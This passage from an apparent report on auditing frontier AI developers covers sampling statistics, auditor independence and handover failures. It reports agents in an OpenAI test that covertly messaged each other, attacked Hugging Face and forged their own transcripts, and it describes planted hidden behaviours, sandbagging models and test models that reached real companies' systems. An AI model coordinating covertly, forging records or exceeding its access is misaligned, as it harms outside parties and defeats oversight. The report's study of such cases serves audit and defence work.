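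Proposals for auditing frontier developers contain little about these duties. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers could disclose to outside evaluators, and the fullest version of the list includes the contractors who supplied human-made data. An auditor would then at least know whom to visit. But the list is meant for finding dangerous capabilities and has no item on consent or pay.

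### How many records are enough

To check whether staff followed a procedure, an auditor usually reads a sample of the records. Suppose the cloud provider has logged a million logins to the machines that hold the model's weights, and its contract requires a second person to approve each one. If the auditor picks records at random, the chance of finding at least one login that broke the rule is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of logins that broke it and k is the number of records the auditor reads. The same formula applies to random checks on a data centre's traffic.

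If 1% of the logins lacked approval, a random sample of 100 records would include at least one breach with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a 95% chance of finding one, an auditor needs to sample k records, where 0.99ᵏ is at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, the smallest sufficient sample is 299 records.

| Share of records that break the rule | Chance that 100 random records reveal a breach | Records needed for a 95% chance |
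|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the auditor needs a sample size of about three divided by the share of bad records. The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

A clean sample of 299 logins shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the logins broke the rule. Out of a million, that still allows for nearly 10,000 unapproved logins. Sampling therefore suits rules that a partner can occasionally break without disaster, such as a deadline for paperwork. It is a poor way to find the one login in which somebody copied the weights, because the auditor would have to read 950,000 of the million records to have a 95% chance of finding it. It would be better to have a computer search every record for missing approvals and then investigate whatever it finds.

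The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sampled records. If half the unapproved logins have a convincing forged approval, the auditor needs to check 598 records instead of 299.

These numbers don't hold if the provider chooses the sample. A provider that removes the bad records reduces the chance of finding one to zero, however many records it hands over. An honest provider's sample can also mislead, because staff who have to produce 300 records by Friday will tend to pick complete ones that are easy to find, while the missing approval may be for an engineer's emergency login at three in the morning. The auditor should get the full list of records, check its length against a separate count, such as the number of connections recorded by the network equipment, and then draw the sample.

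### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

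Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Nobody set a criterion, so this was not an audit in the strict sense, but the researchers faced an auditor's main problem of finding out whether they had seen the relevant records.

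The transcripts that OpenAI first gave the researchers covered only part of the agents' activity in the attack. There were about 285 of them, recording agents' actions and reasoning, and OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also gave the researchers a copy of the message board. The researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify who wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and at first the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack.

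OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board's address. The researchers drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set of about 1,300. METR concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 4.7% of all messages coming from agents outside the set. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so the set recorded only a little over 90% of the board's activity.

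The researchers learned only on their third visit, from the fuller set, that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, making it appear that they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, though all the examples they found were small tests. OpenAI doesn't appear to have chosen the original 285 transcripts to hide anything, and it invited the researchers back to examine more. But a sample chosen for relevance can still omit something important that nobody knew to look for.

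The researchers compared two records of the same events, the messages and the transcripts, to measure what was missing from one of them. Auditors elsewhere could do the same, but the check is weaker if the same fault affects both records. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained control of the system that stored the messages. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

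Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code with an innocent description, the analysing agent did not clearly report this as deceptive.

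GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Auditors would not normally rely on an analyst so closely connected to the suspects, but the researchers had so little time that the alternative was to leave nearly all the transcripts unread.

The evidence therefore supports some findings better than others. The messages and transcripts are strong evidence that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, even if the exact count is uncertain. The evidence for why they did it is weaker. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score their work, but this rests partly on an AI's labels for 100 transcripts, and the researchers had no time to check those labels carefully. The evidence is weakest for findings that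 something did not happen. METR found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of its transcript, but a sufficiently good forgery would leave no sign there.

The scope was also narrow. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned repairs would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that an investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so, which gives readers more information than METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

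### Why a failed test does not prove inability

Tests of what a model can do are also better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. If the testing contractor gets the lead developer's model to write working code that breaks into a network, the result sets a lower bound on the model's ability, provided that the test was sound and the model didn't just copy an answer from its training data. If the contractor fails, the model may lack the ability, or the contractor may have used the wrong prompt. Another tester with better software tools might succeed with the same model.

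Charnock and colleagues explain why limited access makes such false negatives more likely. Evaluators can't try every possible prompt, so the result depends heavily on their methods. The company's safety filters may also block an answer that the model could give. Evaluators can rule this out by testing a version without safeguards. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task is a stronger test, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

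If skilled testers remove a model's safeguards, train it for the task, give it good tools and still fail, a less skilled criminal with the ordinary version will probably fail too. This result lets an evaluator argue for an upper bound on what the model can help such a criminal do. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how the testers compare with the criminal, and it weakens when a better tool appears, even if nobody changes the model.

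If the contractor runs the same task 100 times and the model fails every time, the true success rate could still be almost 3%, by the arithmetic used for the logins. At that rate, an attacker who tries about 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A 3% success rate may be useless to an ordinary customer, but it could be enough for someone who needs to break into a network only once.

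An audit's conclusion should state how long the audit took, what access the auditor had and which methods they used. An auditor can support the claim "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks with black-box access", but not "The model is unable to do this".

### Looking for behaviour a model hides

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. This is one reason Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to see more than a model's outputs.

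Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour by planting some in a model and asking them to look for it. In an auditing game of this kind held in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams with different access investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. Jordan Taylor and colleagues later ran a game with models that deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

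The March result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models to test it on. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some models subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others invented citations when asked for sources on AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess.

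The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and fairly small model. It questioned each model at length and then named ten possible behaviours, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any was right. Using only an ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the rate varied widely by behaviour. It succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with models that withheld information from people who might harm animals, but in only 17 of 64 with models that agreed with users who were wrong.

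The three tools that helped most changed how the investigator prompted the model. One made the model continue a piece of plain text instead of answering a question, another made it write the user's side of the conversation, and the third supplied the first words of its answer. These methods made almost no difference on their own, but the success rate rose to between 52% and 58% when a second AI wrote many varied prompts for them.

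Tools for examining the models' internals gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly less successful. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced success overall to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. In other cases the investigator had useful evidence but failed to see what it meant.

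A clean audit may prove little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and never raises a false alarm. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. If the auditor's method succeeds at that rate, finding nothing should lower the estimate from 20% to about 16%. At the best tool's overall rate of 58%, it should fall to about 9.5%. An auditor can't say which rate applies, because nobody knows which of the 56 models a real frontier model most resembles.

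Real audits could do better or worse than these tests. A stronger investigator would probably use its tools more skilfully, and a human expert might too. But the researchers planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

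### How much access an evaluator needs

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but does not specify what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards mentioned in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
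|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs and written reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | Minimal: topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tuning, the probabilities of each next word, and a view of some internal activity | Substantial: how much training data has dangerous uses, how the developer ran its tests, how well its filters perform | A large jump in ability |
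| AL3 | White-box: also the power to change the model's internal activity and to inspect its filters directly | Comprehensive: the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, transcripts of attacks on the model | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

These levels grade only an evaluator's access to a model, though they are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels. An evaluator with AL3 access could learn a great deal about the lead developer's medical model without learning whether the developer had tested its other models or paid its annotators.

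Time matters as much as access, because evaluators can make little use of deep access in a few days. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

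Developers have reasons to limit access. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its architecture, and a record of successful attacks would be useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by letting evaluators use the deeper tools through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. That seems right for a few trusted evaluators, though the developer has to build and supervise the interface.

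It is less settled whether evaluators need white-box access. Apollo Research says they do for tests of deception, and asks that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary. In AuditBench, the methods that worked best did not look inside the model, but they still needed more access than a public chat window gives, and internal tools helped on some models. Interpretability methods are also improving, so it would be unwise to base an access agreement on what worked best on one set of models.

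Partners should list each kind of access in the contract instead of relying on a label. Apollo asks for written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and a view of the model's internal activity, and calls this white-box access. All of these are black-box or grey-box access on the scale in the table. A developer and an evaluator could therefore sign a contract for "white-box access" and expect different kinds of access.

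### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

A longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model before release. The contractor might spend 20 days evaluating one version while the developer trains another. By the time the report is ready, doctors could be using the newer version, which nobody outside the company has examined.

An auditor working inside the company can compare the hash of the audited weights with the hash of the file that the servers load. An outsider may have to use the statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues recommend from AAL-2 upwards. In outline, such a check could work like this:

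1. While the auditor has the audited version, it asks a set of secret questions many times each and records how often each answer appears.
2. After release, the auditor asks the same questions through ordinary customer accounts, with the same settings.
3. The auditor compares the two sets of answers and investigates any difference too large to be chance.

Suppose the audited model recommends a particular drug in 70% of 400 attempts, and the deployed model recommends it in 55% of 400. Two samples of this size from the same model would typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 15 points is good evidence that something has changed. With only 50 attempts each, the same gap would be much less convincing.

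The check can't show what changed. The developer may have replaced the weights, edited the standing instructions, tightened a filter or compressed the model to save money. Any of these could matter to a doctor, so the auditor should ask about every mismatch.

Matching answers do not prove that the deployed model is the one that was audited. Two versions can give the same answers to several hundred questions and differ on one the auditor never asked, especially if one version contains a hidden trigger. Developers may also send different users to different models, or change which users get which model at different times of day. The auditor should therefore spread its questions over several accounts and several weeks, and should keep the developer from identifying those accounts. Otherwise, the developer could send them the audited model and give everyone else a different one.

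## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the audited company report bad news

An auditor who discovers that doctors are using a different model from the one the contractor tested still has to report it. If the developer chose the auditor, pays them and can hire somebody else next year, the auditor may lose the developer's business by reporting it.

People who trust paid auditors rely mainly on the auditors' concern for their reputation, but also on professional duty and disclosure. A favourable report is worth buying only if customers believe it, so an auditor that approved a dangerous company could lose all its other clients. Desai argues that accountants and security assessors have spent decades developing standards of independence, and that auditors should stand by findings that the developer disputes. She accepts that an auditor who helped design the controls under review deserves suspicion.

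Sceptics reply that companies want favourable reports and soon learn which auditors write them. An opinion article in Financial Express compares AI developers to a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings to publish.

A rough calculation shows when reputation is enough to keep an auditor honest. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected $1.2 million in fees. If a false approval has a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $24 million for honesty to be more profitable. At a 20% chance, the threshold falls to $6 million. Reputation should therefore work best when an auditor has many other clients and outsiders regularly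 check its work, and badly when a specialist has only two clients and nobody repeats its audits.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

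Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some paid as little as 10,000 (about $200). Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, should have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

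1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

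Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73% of the plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

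Under the new rules, the share of false readings was about 80% lower, at roughly 5%. The change can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance for plants under the new rules. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of particle readings just inside the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

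Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Pollution fell mainly in waste water and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

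The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only at plants that expected a serious penalty.

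The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Two years is also too short to find out whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Clothing factories and credit ratings

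Audits of factory working conditions show a pattern similar to the one in Gujarat. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when the same individual had audited the factory before. This was not a randomised experiment, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have been better run.

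In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. Weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but the arson doesn't explain why people couldn't get out. Factories usually pay for their own SA8000 certification, so the case fits the sceptics' argument. It doesn't prove the argument, because the inspectors could have missed the hazards through haste or poor training, or the managers could have unlocked the doors for the visit.

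Credit rating agencies provide some evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their auditors, often pay them and can replace them, much as the plants in Gujarat did. Auditors there filed false reports even though the rules already included certificates, a limit on consecutive audits and penalties for lying. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors could fail in the same way if nobody checked the audits.

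Checking auditors' work would be harder in AI. A pollution reading is a number that can be compared with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement cheaply. Two honest AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model can help make a weapon because one of them wrote better prompts, so it would be unfair to pay them according to how closely their results match another evaluator's. Repeat checks would work better for facts that records can settle, such as whether the lead developer tested the March version before doctors used it.

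An overseer could also check auditors by planting an error. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who commissions an inspection secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. An overseer could, with the agreement of the developer's board, remove one release's test log from the records before an audit. If the auditor looked at that release and reported nothing wrong, the overseer would have good reason to examine the rest of the audit.

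The market for frontier AI audits is also much smaller than the one in the Gujarat study, which had 42 audit firms in its first year. Only a handful of organisations can judge a frontier model. A small market can make reputation more valuable because everyone hears about a bad audit, but losing a client also hurts an auditor more. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets may encourage better audits, but that recent US history shows concentration isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

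The Gujarat regulator could close a plant, whereas a bad report had no automatic consequence in most of the AI audit arrangements of 2026. An honest auditor may therefore do less good in AI than in Gujarat.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them

METR does not accept payment for evaluating companies' models and has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which AVERI permits. METR's money comes from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individual donors and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. METR says a small part also comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, announced that it and METR would share about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, to develop tests for dangerous AI abilities.

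METR uses free computing from the companies it evaluates. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supplied credits, and METR describes its free tokens as "significant". The computing bill for the Hugging Face investigation suggests they would be expensive to replace.

METR also depends on developers for access. A company that disliked a report could deny METR access in future, which would severely limit its work. So far METR has still published bad news, and OpenAI signed another agreement with it after its report on the Hugging Face attack. This is encouraging, but the attack was already public when METR began its investigation. OpenAI might have reacted differently to a damaging finding that nobody else knew about.

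Donors can influence an evaluator too. Many of them are probably already worried about AI, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing wrong might have trouble raising funds. Disclosure helps readers allow for this. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *support us* page. The list includes $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can see that Epoch relies heavily on one donor.

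Commercial evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and firms such as Schellman earn their fees from the companies they assess. But philanthropy probably could not pay for regular audits of the whole industry. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable business model and asks who will pay them.

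The developer usually chooses the auditor regardless of who pays, even under the White House accord and the Illinois law. When Apollo Research reports on OpenAI, readers should check who paid for the time of Apollo's six people and whether Apollo hopes to win more work from OpenAI.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need the company's staff to be honest with them. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response. Wang had campaigned for slower AI development.

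Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry and suspected the three researchers of giving secrets about model design to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

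The researchers deny sharing any confidential information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He says OpenAI complained in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

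Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her statement, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the researchers violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, it said it had no problem with the access itself.

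OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding a leak, since details of its model designs could help competitors. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. OpenAI has published no evidence against the researchers and says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts may be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about messaging, and OpenAI could have enforced it more harshly because of what they were saying.

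The dismissals have probably made auditing harder either way. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have a grievance against OpenAI, so their statements are weak evidence of how its staff feel. But even an engineer who fully believed OpenAI's account could decide it was safer to tell METR as little as possible.

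The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed its agreement with METR in November. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request was modest, and OpenAI could have met it before METR arrived.

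### What each remedy would cost and prevent

The cost figures here are rough, and those for audits are based on an estimate by AVERI and its co-authors that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million.

| Remedy | Likely cost | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund that pays all auditors | At least $6 million for one round of audits of the six accord companies | A developer withholding or cutting the fee after a bad report | The developer picks a lenient auditor |
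| Assignment by lottery or by a regulator | Little money, but a risk of a poor match between auditor and company | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The auditor does careless work, or the developer restricts access |
| A fixed term without early dismissal | The developer may be stuck with a weak auditor | The threat of dismissal during the term | The auditor softens its last report to win a new term |
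| A cooling-off period before an auditor may join the developer, or the reverse | Fewer candidates in a field already short of them | Auditors pleasing a future employer or protecting a former one | Pressure from current fees |
| Protection for staff who speak to auditors | Some legal and management time, and a small risk of leaks | Punishment for honest answers | The auditor never meets the people who know |
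| Repeat checks on a fifth of the work | Perhaps $1.2 million more per round | Invented or careless findings | Honest disagreement over difficult tests |

Several of these remedies would do little on their own. Duflo and colleagues point out that if a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can keep looking for a lenient one. If outsiders check the readings but the plant still chooses, auditors can still gain some business from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. By their tentative estimate, the whole package in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

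A guaranteed three-year term with no renewal would remove both the threat of dismissal and the hope of another contract. The old rules in Gujarat set only a maximum of three years, so a plant could replace its auditor after one. A guaranteed term would also give auditors time to understand a complicated company, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as finance. Compulsory changes of auditor can be hard to get into law. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported them in 2002, but Congress left them out of its reforms.

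The six accord companies could set up most of such a scheme by contract. They would pay into a fund, and an outside body would keep a list of qualified teams. A developer could reject a team with ties to a competitor, but its auditor would be drawn by lottery from the rest. A second team would repeat part of the audit. The companies have little reason to agree to this while they can choose their own auditors, so it may take a law or pressure from large customers to make them agree.

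A long cooling-off period would be harder to justify. A permanent ban on former employees would exclude many people who understand these companies, including Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR in 2022. A cooling-off period of a year or two would remove the most obvious conflicts and would no longer exclude her.

Protecting staff is probably the cheapest remedy, and a developer could start immediately. The developer and the auditor would agree in writing on which subjects employees may discuss and which messaging service they should use. Managers could not read the messages, and if the company suspected a leak, somebody independent would read them. Before dismissing anyone who had recently worked with an auditor, the company would give that person written reasons and show its evidence to the independent board committee that the accord requires. If OpenAI's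 evidence against the three researchers is as strong as it says, this procedure would have helped the company too.

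## Why projects spread over many organisations are hard to audit

Even an honest auditor with no fear of losing the client can miss a project's main danger if it lies outside the organisation they audit. Suppose a separate auditor examines each organisation in the four-partner project. All four auditors could work carefully and report accurately, and the model could still harm patients because something went wrong when one partner handed work to another.

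Brundage and colleagues worry about this abstraction error and describe four versions of it. They had a single AI company in mind, but each error is easier to make when several organisations share the work.

### The four errors in the four-partner project

An auditor may examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system, and readers may then assume that the result applies to everything the company runs. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. In the four-partner project, the auditor might examine the version of the model on general sale and find it well controlled, while the contractor still has an early snapshot, the cloud provider stores dozens of copies, and a hospital chain runs a customised version on its own servers. If no partner has a full list of versions and copies, the auditor has to get each partner's own list and compare them.

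Configuration drift happens when somebody changes the settings around a model, such as its filters or tools, after an audit. In a shared project, different partners control different settings. A contractor might test the model in May, and in June the developer might connect it to a database of drug interactions that another company updates every week. The contractor's report would then describe only the May configuration. A contract can require a new audit after such a change, but whoever makes the change has to know that another partner's finding depended on the old setting.

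Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the university removes patients' names from its transcripts but leaves in the date and the clinic, and the developer buys a list of clinic appointments that has names but no medical details. Two auditors might each approve one dataset, but a model trained on both could link a named patient to a conversation about an illness. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with dangerous abilities fairly safe, so an auditor who tested only the model would overestimate the risk.

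Finally, an auditor can check the wrong systems, for example a company's public service but not the systems that store its model weights. In a shared project, those systems may belong to another organisation. If a developer gives a contractor a copy of the weights, a thief can steal them from the contractor, however good the developer's own security is. An audit also needs to cover evaluators, because an evaluator that works with several rival developers is an attractive target for anyone who wants their secrets. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive.

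Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to avoid these errors by examining a company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its decision-making together. In one company, a single agreement can give the auditor access to all three. In the four-partner project, most of the hardware is at the cloud provider, some of the test systems are at the contractor, and four separate management teams make the decisions.

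### What four good audits add up to

A handover is any point where one partner relies on something that another supplied, such as data, a model, a machine, a test result or an assurance. Suppose each auditor finds 90% of the serious failures that arise inside its partner. Suppose also that 40% of all serious failures arise at handovers, and that no audit covers them. The audits together then find:

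0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.54

So four audits that are each 90% effective find only 54% of the project's serious failures. The next table compares some ways to find more.

| Change to the audits | Share of serious failures found |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| The partner audits find every internal failure | 60% |
| New handover tests find half of the handover failures | 74% |
| New handover tests find 90% of the handover failures | 90% |

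With these invented figures, adding rough handover tests would find many more of the missed failures than perfecting the audits of the partners. Which option helps more depends on the share of failures that arise at handovers. If that share were 10%, the original audits would find 81% of all failures. Perfecting them would add nine percentage points, while the rough handover tests would add only five.

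The share probably rises with the number of partners. Four organisations can form six pairs, and ten can form 45. Not every pair exchanges anything, but a large project can easily have more handovers than partners.

### Four developers and one contractor

The intrusions during Irregular's tests in 2026 were largely a handover failure. On 18 September, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

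OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was separate from the incidents involving Irregular, as was an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). However, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) connects the Hugging Face attack with Irregular.

| Developer | What its models reached | How the developer learned of it | When the public learned |
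|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations' systems, and others in a fourth incident | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July; September for the fourth incident |
| OpenAI | A website with the same name as the invented target | Irregular, on 29 July | By 7 August |
| Meta | A third-party service | Irregular, in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies' systems | Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

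Responsibility was divided between Irregular and Anthropic. Irregular built the test environment and chose the name of an invented company, which turned out to match a real website. Anthropic wrote the instructions, in which it told Claude there was no internet access, and ran the models without the safeguards it puts on released versions. Internet access can be reasonably safe in a test environment if the instructions set clear limits and somebody watches the network, and telling a model it has no internet access is harmless if that is true. Giving Claude internet access while telling it that it had none was dangerous, but an auditor who reviewed only the environment or only the instructions could have approved what they saw.

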